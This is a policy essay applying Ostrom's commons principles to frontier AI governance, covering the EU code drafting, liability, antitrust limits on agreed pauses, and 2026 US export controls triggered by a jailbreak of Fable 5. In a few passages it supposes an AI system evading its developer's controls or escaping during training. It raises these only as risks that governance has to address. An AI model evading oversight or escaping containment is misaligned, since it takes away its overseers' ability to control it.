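Ostrom's third principle is that "most individuals affected by the operational rules can participate in modifying the operational ..." Operational rules are the everyday ones, such as who may open a sluice and for how long. Her main reason for the principle was that people who deal with the water and with one another every day can adjust the rules to suit their circumstances. When outside experts designed irrigation systems without the farmers, the result was often an inefficient system that the farmers would not work together to run.

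Taking part also seems to help people put up with a poor share. In a federation of irrigation societies in the Philippines, farmers in the downstream societies were more likely to run short of water for part of the year. But when a researcher asked members about their main irrigation problems, nobody complained about how the federation divided the water, and 65 percent named the yearly damage to their dam. They had worked out the formula for sharing water themselves. (Many of the downstream farmers also had better-watered land elsewhere, which must have made the formula easier to accept.)

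In such places, the people who made the rules also bore most of the loss if the rules failed. The companies and towns that pumped groundwater from the West Basin near Los Angeles relied on it to store water for times of peak demand. If they had ruined it by pumping too much, they and their customers would have had to replace 52,400 acre-feet of storage at about $57,500 per acre-foot, or $3 billion in total.

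The principle's wording is ambiguous when the people who make the rules aren't the people harmed if the rules fail. On a narrow reading, the individuals "affected by the operational rules" are those who have to obey them, so developers could meet the principle by writing a joint safety code without consulting anyone else. On a broad reading, a rule about when to release a dangerous model also affects everyone it fails to protect, so most of humanity should take part in making it. The distinction didn't matter for Valencia's irrigators, because the farmers who had to obey the rules were also the ones who went without water when the rules failed.

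### How a well-run group can harm outsiders

From 1992 to 1995, five producers of lysine, an additive in animal feed, ran a price-fixing cartel that had much of what Ostrom looked for. Its membership was clear. The producers met regularly, sometimes under cover of a trade association, and agreed how much each could sell. They reported their sales every month, and a company that sold more than its share was supposed to compensate by buying from one that had sold less. The cartel benefited its members but raised costs for farmers around the world, who had no part in it. It collapsed after an executive at one of the companies secretly recorded the meetings for the FBI.

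Ostrom limited her book to resources within a single country, each used by 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on it. These users could substantially harm one another but could not do major harm to anyone else. She explicitly excluded pollution that one group inflicts on another, as well as any group able to form a cartel and move the market price. Frontier AI meets almost none of these conditions. The participation principle may still hold for AI, but the evidence for it comes from groups unlike frontier developers.

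A group of developers could therefore have clear membership, honest monitors and fair penalties, and still agree to take far too much risk. The earlier example of a careless developer shows how much it matters who writes the rules. That developer's extra risk raises the world's expected damage by $384 billion a year. Suppose each group of rule-makers weighs its own gain against its own share of that damage, and the United States would bear a quarter of it, roughly its share of the world economy.

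| Who makes the rule | Share of the damage they count | Yearly gain above which they allow the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The careless developer | 1% | $3.8 billion |
| Five developers together | 5% | $19 billion |
| The United States | 25% | $96 billion |
| All countries | 100% | $384 billion |

In this example, a national legislature would be five times as strict as the developers but would still ignore three-quarters of the damage. Even the last row leaves out future generations, who would never be born if the catastrophe were human extinction.

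### Who has a reason to write strict rules?

Stern's version of the principle for global problems calls for meaningful participation by "the range of interested and affected parties". This includes the people who would be harmed, but it doesn't explain why those causing most of the damage would write rules against it if they can shift the harm to others, a problem Stern also raised.

Frontier developers do have some reasons to support safety rules. They could be among the victims of a catastrophe, and they may fear that an accident would bring harsher laws or hope that strict rules will hold back their rivals. But each of these reasons leads a company to support only as much safety as suits it, and the last may lead it to support rules that do little for safety. Chesterman suspects, in his essay for Just Security, that the largest companies call for regulation partly because they hope friendly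 rules will strengthen their position and raise competitors' costs.

The mismatch he describes between leverage over AI and interest in regulating it applies to countries as well as companies: those with the most of one have the least of the other. Small countries mostly have to accept rules that others make. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* explains why the United States in particular has little appetite for a treaty. Other countries need its agreement because most frontier models come from there, but it can deal with most of its own concerns through state and federal law.

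The European Union is in nearly the opposite position. Chatham House, a British think tank, notes that critics accuse European policymakers of over-regulating without having "skin in the game", because Europe has few frontier AI companies. Europeans do have a stake in Ostrom's sense, since a catastrophe could kill them as easily as Americans, but they lack control over the developers. Risse argues in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that none of the three major regulatory systems combines enough reach, technological power and protection of rights.

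The mismatch between who writes the rules and who bears the risk is only partial. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for limits on their own industry, and the EU has passed binding rules for companies based mostly in California. The EU controls access to a market of some 450 million people, which gives it leverage that most affected outsiders don't have.

### Who took part in writing the rules

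Developers consult outside experts about their safety frameworks, but their own executives and boards approve the text. Anthropic came closest to giving outsiders power in 2023, when it set up a trust that gained the right to choose some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors, so they are independent of the shareholders but not accountable to the public.

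The drafting of the EU code was far more open. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting in September 2024, and an earlier consultation had drawn almost 430 submissions, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and received 354 written comments on the first draft.

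But participants did not all have the same access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with another campaign group, LobbyControl, describes separate workshops where the companies that build general-purpose models met the chairs. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could not attend. At the larger meetings, their representatives submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the organisers normally took the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant recalled officials telling them then that only minor changes were still possible.

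| | Model developers | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|
| General meetings and written comments | Yes | Yes |
| Separate workshops with the chairs | At each drafting stage | One, after the third draft |
| Power to withhold a signature | Yes | No |

Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers, who were in fact only about one in twelve of the organisations. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that a Commission spokesman denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had used the same channels. The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's own description of the process, which invited developers to extra workshops because the code was mainly addressed to them. The Commission also promised to share the minutes of these workshops with all participants (European Commission, *Second draft of the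 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*), but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said they never received them.

It is harder to tell how much this access changed the text. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to let developers choose whether to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the third draft did so. The copyright rules also became weaker. Developers probably influenced these changes, though Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying and could not see how the chairs reached their decisions. The final code still requires signatories to assess the dangers closest to catastrophe, including whether a model could escape human control or help someone make biological weapons. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless finds that industry participation significantly shaped the code and that developers have considerable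 discretion in how they comply.

Companies' power to refuse to sign the code may have mattered more than the workshops. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that officials came to measure success by whether big companies signed, which let the companies bargain by threatening not to. They also report that leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text near the end of the process. But the AI Act itself is binding, which weakened the companies' position. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods work equally well, and the Commission can give the code legal force without anyone's signature.

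International meetings have involved more countries but produced fewer obligations. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. About 60 countries backed the Paris summit's statement in 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a 39-member UN advisory body, found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the recent international initiatives it examined, and 118 belonged to none. The General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel in 2025 to assess evidence, but the panel cannot order a developer to stop.

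### How much risk will the public accept?

Surveys consistently find support for tighter control of AI. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58 percent of American adults worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much, as did 56 percent of the AI experts it surveyed. But 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with only 17 percent of the public. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 88 percent of people thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product.

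The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. Sixty-four percent said developers should not build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it, and 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for such limits, and answers about a technology that doesn't exist yet are sensitive to how the question is worded.

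These surveys asked about attitudes, not about what yearly chance of a catastrophe people would accept. Britain has tried to answer such a question for nuclear power. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the inspector recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The executive published a document for public comment in 1988 and revised it in 1992. Under the document's limit, no large industrial plant should expose a member of the public to more than a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year.

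In the earlier example, an AI accident that would kill a billion people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. With about eight billion people in the world, each person's chance of dying in it would be about one in 8,000 a year, which is over the British limit. Even that limit is lenient for such an accident, because regulators usually demand lower odds for accidents that kill many people at once.

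Citizens' assemblies try to find out what people think after they have had time to learn about a subject. In 2023, organisers of the People's Panel on AI recruited 11 members of the British public to follow events around the Bletchley summit. The panel called for a global governing body that would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of poorer countries. The same year, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. This gave the public some influence over how a model behaves, but Anthropic chose the question and did not ask whether to build more dangerous models.

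Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, want the UN to hold multinational consultations on how much global risk from AI is acceptable, and to help low- and middle-income countries take part. This role suits the UN, which can bring governments together but has little technical capacity to inspect developers. The consultations' conclusions would need some way to become binding rules, or developers could ignore them.

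### Remedies for exclusion

| Remedy | What it gives outsiders | Whom it still leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on rule-making bodies | A voice, and sometimes a vote | Anyone the organisers don't invite |
| Elected legislatures | Binding rules | Foreigners and future generations |
| Liability | Compensation, and a reason for developers to take care | Victims who die or cannot prove the cause |
| Compulsory insurance | An insurer with a reason to check on the developer | Anyone whose losses exceed the cover |
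| A right to object | A chance to delay or reopen a decision | People who never hear of the decision |

A seat is worth little unless its holder can vote or at least speak, as the EU meetings showed. The holder also has to represent somebody. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but cannot veto anything. A similar office for AI would cost little to set up, but it would be easy to overrule.

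Legislatures are the strongest remedy on the list because they can compel developers, but they are also open to lobbying. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's later proposals to loosen data protection and AI rules with what technology companies had asked for. Similarities between the two don't prove influence, but they are a reason to publish who met whom and what they requested.

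Liability would make outsiders' losses count even if no outsider helped write the rules. The EU dropped a planned directive that would have helped people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that a company that ignored the code might still look negligent in American courts.

An ordinary damages claim can only be brought after a catastrophe, which is too late. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose an AI system does $10 million of damage while evading its developer's controls, and the court finds that the same conduct carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The court would add punitive damages equal to the expected damage from that catastrophe, which is $1 billion. However, the judge would need an estimate of the risk, which experts cannot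 agree on, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. In this example they would be a hundred times the compensation. Compulsory insurance would ensure that some of the damages could be paid, but the maximum cover, as with a mutual insurer, would be far less than the losses from a catastrophe.

A weak right to object already exists. The European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the code in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). A member of the European Parliament had complained that the code allowed exemptions from a duty to record energy use. The Ombudswoman's recommendations do not bind the Commission. American nuclear law gives people a stronger right to object. Anyone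 whose interests a reactor licence may affect can ask for a hearing, and the regulator generally presumes that people who live within 50 miles qualify. Frontier developers need no such licence, so there is no equivalent decision to challenge, and their systems could harm people at any distance.

The most promising combination is probably a law that sets the tolerable level of risk after public consultation and gives outsiders the right to challenge a developer's claim to have met it. Liability could then cover smaller harms, where victims survive to sue and courts can estimate the damage.

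### Disagreement, expertise and delay

People in different countries want different things from AI. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 57 percent of people in emerging economies said they trusted AI systems, compared with 39 percent in advanced ones. But countries that share a risk cannot each choose their own level of it. If every country had a veto, the most cautious would decide for all. At present, the countries that host developers decide, and the least cautious of them can expose everyone else to the risk. The ozone treaty's rule, which required majorities among both rich and poor countries, is one way to avoid both extremes.

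Most people also can't judge whether a test of a model's hacking skill is sound. They can still say how much risk they will accept, although experts can influence the answer by how they present the evidence. Developers still have to help write the technical rules, for the reason Ostrom gave about irrigation experts. In *The AI power paradox*, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman go further and argue that international bodies must include technology companies even though nobody elected them. Suleyman runs Microsoft's AI division, so he has an interest in the answer. Companies can supply knowledge without having a vote on how much danger other people should face.

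Consultation takes time, and models change every few months. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends over five months on abortion law before making its recommendations. A panel that slow could not approve individual models, but it could set a risk limit for regulators to apply to each new one. Such a limit would go out of date much more slowly than a list of forbidden capabilities.

Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Suppose AI would lead to medicines that save a million lives a year, and a stricter rule would postpone them by one year. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, the rule would save more lives than it loses, in expectation, only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Whether a particular rule would do that is uncertain, and patients waiting for treatment may judge the rule differently from healthy people. Those patients are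 also outsiders affected by the rule, so a body that claims to represent everyone at risk should include them.

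## How can company, national and international rules fit together?

Company, national and international rules can fit together if each layer handles the dangers it can detect and a higher layer can step in when a lower one fails. By December 2026 the United States had parts of such a system. But its government had stopped two models with an unpublished order, its competition law discouraged developers from agreeing to hold back, and no international body could stop anyone.

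Three of Ostrom's principles bear on how rules at different levels fit together, and they support one another: the right to organise, quick and cheap ways to settle disputes, and nested enterprises. If officials believe that only they may make rules, a fisher who dislikes a local rule can ask them to overturn it. Even honest users will disagree about what a rule means, so they need someone to settle the dispute before it spreads. A committee that runs one irrigation ditch cannot manage a whole river, so large systems need several layers of organisation. The evidence for two of these principles is weaker in large systems, where Fleischman and colleagues found mixed results for nesting and no support for the right to organise.

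### What is the smallest unit?

In Valencia's irrigation system, the smallest unit is a few neighbours who share a side ditch. AI has several candidates for the smallest unit. One is a single company, which writes its own safety framework. But a company isn't a self-governing group in Ostrom's sense, because its staff answer to the same managers rather than to one another.

A group of companies comes closer. In June 2026 Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes to score each jailbreak on four things: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it needs, and how easily other people could find it. Developers know these details better than officials do, so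 it makes sense for them to write this rule together.

A sector such as medicine or banking can also be a local unit, and it is the natural one for everyday harm. A hospital regulator soon hears when a diagnostic tool misreads scans, and most of the harm falls on patients the regulator already protects. A state like California has authority over the companies based there, but its residents are only about 0.5 percent of the people a global catastrophe would threaten. The natural local unit for catastrophic risk is the group of developers, even though most of the harm would fall outside that group.

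### Harm that doesn't stay local

Local rules work best when mistakes stay local. In the earlier example, ten valleys each made their own forest rules. Each set of rules had a one-in-ten chance of failing, so the valleys would almost never lose all ten forests. Suppose instead that ten countries write separate rules for frontier AI with the same chance of failure, and that any one failure releases a model that can harm everyone. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. A single set of rules for all ten countries would have only a 10 percent chance of failing if it were as reliable as each separate set.

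Strict rules in one country may also lead developers to move their work to another. Suppose a country's rule halves the yearly risk from its developers' work, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but a share m of the work moves to a country where doing all of it would carry a 2 percent yearly risk. The total yearly risk is then about 0.5(1 − m) + 2m percent, so the rule reduces the risk only if less than a third of the work moves.

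Frontier AI work is hard to move quickly because most of the chips are in American data centres, so the share that moved would probably be well under a third at first. That share could grow over ten years as companies choose where to build new data centres. Rules that apply to everyone who sells in a market, like the EU's, are harder to escape by moving, but they have less effect on what a developer does before it sells anything. National control weakens further once a developer publishes a model's weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can help even then, but only at the right chokepoints.

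### What competition law lets developers agree

The right to organise requires governments to leave users free to make their own rules. American competition law gives AI developers much less freedom. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat an agreed pause in AI development as an agreement to limit output.

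Safety might not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The court rejected this argument because Congress had decided that competition serves the public. Felstead allows that judges might be more sympathetic about AI, where most of the risk falls on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company that wrongly expected a court to accept the defence could owe three times the damages.

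The table follows Felstead's analysis, with a judgement in the last column about how well each arrangement would work.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Likely effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings about dangers | Fairly low, though unclear for unreleased models | None |
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Little | Little, because rivals carry on |
| Each developer hires the same auditor, which can trigger pauses | Moderate | Depends on the auditor |
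| A formal agreement to pause, with checks and penalties | High | The strongest of the private arrangements |
| A law that requires a pause | Almost none | Strong, but only where the law applies |

Felstead points out that verification and penalties would make a pause more likely to last, but would also be the best evidence in court that an illegal agreement exists. A developer that wanted to leave the agreement could break it, since its rivals could hardly ask a judge to enforce it.

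The uncertainty already affects milder kinds of cooperation. According to Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' worries about competition law as a central reason for not collaborating more. In February, the two federal competition agencies requested comments on how competitors may collaborate. In response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them for a clear exemption for work on AI safety.

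European law has been more flexible in at least one comparable case. In 1999 the European Commission let manufacturers with over 90 percent of Europe's washing-machine sales agree to stop making and importing the least efficient machines. The agreement reduced choice, but it saved electricity and cut pollution. An agreement among AI companies not to release models that fail a safety test would be similar in form but could cost the companies far more.

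Members of Congress proposed an American antitrust exemption in July 2026. The US Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from a Democratic and a Republican senator, would let developers share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models. Before any joint delay, they would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing. They would not need approval, but if sued, they would have to prove that reducing risk was essentially their only purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in a bill tracker, lists no Senate action after the bill's introduction on 23 July, and nine co-sponsors from both parties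 for a companion bill in the House.

This is close to what Ostrom's principle requires, and the burden of proof is a reasonable guard against disguised cartels. But the bill would keep the developers' notices secret from the public, so affected outsiders might never learn that several companies had found a danger serious enough to stop for. A public summary without the technical details would largely fix this.

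### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using the section on this framework to create a mandatory licence.

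Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week later, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cyber defenders. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality on such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

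The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The Fox Business article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes this as unlocking the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic tried the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report on eight other models, and all eight could reproduce it.

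The legal basis was also new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

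On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The government cleared it for general release on 8 July.

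The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licence, whatever the order says. The think tank usually opposes the administration, but its conclusion is hard to dispute, because OpenAI could legally have refused the request but had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

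The episode filled one gap in American law by showing that the government could take a model off the market within hours. But a graduated system needs known rules, and other developers could not learn from this case what would get a model stopped. Some secrecy is reasonable, since published hacking tests would help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simple measure of computing power or capability, so developers at least know whether the government will review their model.

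### Should federal law override state law?

Congress has argued for years about whether to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state law, so blocking one requires a court ruling or an act of Congress.

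OpenAI proposed a compromise on the same day as the June order. Under what it calls "reverse federalism", states try out rules first, and Congress then adopts the ones the states agree on. The federal law would replace state laws on frontier safety but leave states free to regulate other matters, such as child protection. It would require tests before a model's release, but the tests could not block the release, and a developer could release the model if the evaluators missed their deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the strength of the requirement would then depend on the agency's staffing.

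Uniform rules have an advantage here. California's regulators have no special knowledge of pathogens or runaway AI systems that federal regulators could not learn, and a developer that has to satisfy many states may spend more on lawyers than on safety. But Congress can override state law with either a floor, which sets a minimum and lets states go further, or a ceiling, which also forbids stricter rules. A floor is enough to deal with harm that crosses borders, because the danger comes from the most lenient state, while a ceiling mainly saves companies money. California's SB 53 already includes a version of the floor, because the state can accept a federal incident report in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict.

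A federal ceiling on state rules would make more sense once a federal agency had the power to stop a dangerous model and had shown that it would use it. Until then, the ceiling would override modest state laws while better protection was still only a promise.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Valencia's water court hears disputes on Thursdays and decides them on the spot. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in early 2026, when the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that by June the government was treating the company's models as too dangerous for either itself or foreigners to use.

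Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's influence over its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in mid-November that this ruling still stood, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

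The first appeals ruling took about seven months. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in that time, so its products changed twice while the courts were deciding. A start-up with less money might have given in at once. The case also concerns the right to organise. A customer may refuse a supplier's conditions, but the government went further and penalised a developer for keeping a limit on its own technology. Other developers may conclude that such limits are risky to adopt.

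The June dispute took only 18 days from the order imposing controls to its repeal, but no neutral party was involved. The department that imposed the controls also decided when Anthropic had done enough. Developers cannot rely on the June executive order in court either, because it creates no enforceable rights. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the executive order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass the courts.

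A better arrangement would be a small standing panel of technical experts with security clearance, which had to rule within, say, ten days. Much of the June dispute was about whether the jailbreak let people do anything they couldn't already do with other public models, which independent testers could have checked in a few days. The model should stay off while the panel decides, since a mistaken stop costs money but a mistaken release may be irreversible. Unlike Valencia's court, the panel should not consist of the users themselves, in this case AI companies, because they gain while a competitor's model is unavailable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is transparent and fair.

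### The international layer at the end of 2026

The most practical part of the international layer is a network of government institutes that test AI models. When it first met in San Francisco in November 2024, its ten members included the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to create its own institute, according to LawAI. The institutes can compare methods and test models together, but they cannot order a developer to do anything.

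National rules can also undercut this work. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. The American order came three days after the release and covered every foreign national, so as written it included the institute's British staff. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear whether the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

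The United States and China have agreed on very little. Their officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Since then, the United States has taken steps towards the incident hotline that Amodei mentioned. The nuclear statement includes no means of verification, but it shows that the two governments can accept the same limit when neither gains much from crossing it.

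On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of those who would misuse it. Britain's institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute also warned the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

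The second and third aims match Ostrom's monitoring principle. The proposal does not yet limit what developers may build or include penalties. Its main advantage is that China belongs to the G20, but the group works by consensus, so one large member can block an agreement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) therefore concludes that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

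Britain intends to seek an international agreement on AI regulation before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Starting with national law may work better, since American producers of ozone-depleting chemicals came to support the ozone treaty once stricter national laws were on the way.

### Which layer should come first?

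The argument for having company, national and international rules is that each level can act on what it observes. A company can act on its training logs, and a national agency on secret intelligence, without waiting for the United Nations. One level may also catch a danger that another misses.

The argument for starting with international rules is that a single gap in coverage can be enough for a catastrophe. International rules have often followed disasters. Countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. If the first AI disaster is irreversible, rules adopted afterward will be too late.

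But early rules tend to be weak. Rabitz (2025) explains why in *A theory of international technology regulation*. When a technology is new, countries are unsure of its effects and a few of them hold most of the capacity, so they agree only on vague or voluntary measures. Agreement gets easier later, but by then industries and laws have developed around the technology, so the binding rules mostly repeat the early ones. On this theory, what the Manchester Compact leaves out could matter for decades, even if the compact is not binding.

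The earlier example of five developers, each with a 1 percent yearly risk, helps to compare the options. Suppose three are American, and that a strict rule cuts a developer's risk to 0.2 percent and a mild one to 0.5 percent.

| Rules in force | Joint yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| Strict American law, nothing elsewhere | 2.6% |
| Mild treaty covering all five | 2.5% |
| Strict treaty covering all five | 1.0% |

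A strict law in one country reduces the joint risk here about as much as a mild treaty, and one legislature can pass it. But it cannot bring that risk below the 2 percent that comes from the two foreign developers, and it helps less if work moves abroad. It therefore makes sense to start with national law while negotiating a treaty. The law could include limits that tighten automatically when other countries adopt the same ones, which would give those countries a reason to join.

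### A division of tasks, tested on one model

| Layer | What it can see | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Training logs, internal use, security of the weights | Test and monitor models, stop its own training runs, report near misses |
| Group of developers | Weaknesses that several models share | Warn one another within a day, keep a common scale of severity |
| State or sector | Failures in hospitals, banks and other local uses | Handle complaints and compensation, protect whistleblowers |
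| National government | Intelligence, and evaluators' findings from every domestic developer | Set the tolerable risk, stop models, answer to a review panel |
| International body | Differences between countries' limits | Agree on a common limit, pass on warnings, organise joint tests |

Each layer should be able to act without permission from above, and the next one up should take over if it misses a deadline.

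Suppose an American developer finishes training a model. It is ordinary at hacking, but a certain jailbreak makes it give a novice real help in making a pathogen. The same jailbreak works on two rivals' public models. A Chinese developer is four months behind and plans to publish the weights of a similar model.

| When | What should happen | What the rules of December 2026 provide |
|---|---|---|
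| Day 1 | The developer restricts the model and tells the government | The developer's own framework decides; California might hear in its next regular summary of internal risks |
| Day 2 | It warns its rivals, who block the jailbreak | Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share such warnings |
| Day 5 | Developers agree to delay similar models | A joint delay might break competition law |
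| Day 10 | The government confirms the danger and suspends the release | The voluntary framework selects models by hacking ability, so it might not cover this one; another export-control order is possible |
| Day 20 | A panel reviews the suspension | Ordinary courts, which may take months |
| Month 4 | The Chinese developer keeps its weights private under a common limit | No such limit exists |

The early steps mostly work already, and Congress could supply the next three, but no national law can supply the last one. Without it, the American suspension doesn't remove the danger, but it does gain about four useful months, in which companies that make DNA to order could start screening for the pathogen and health agencies could stock up on treatments.

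The timetable would not work for a model that escaped from its developer's computers on the first night of training. Only the developer could react in time, so national and international rules would need to have required strong containment before training began.
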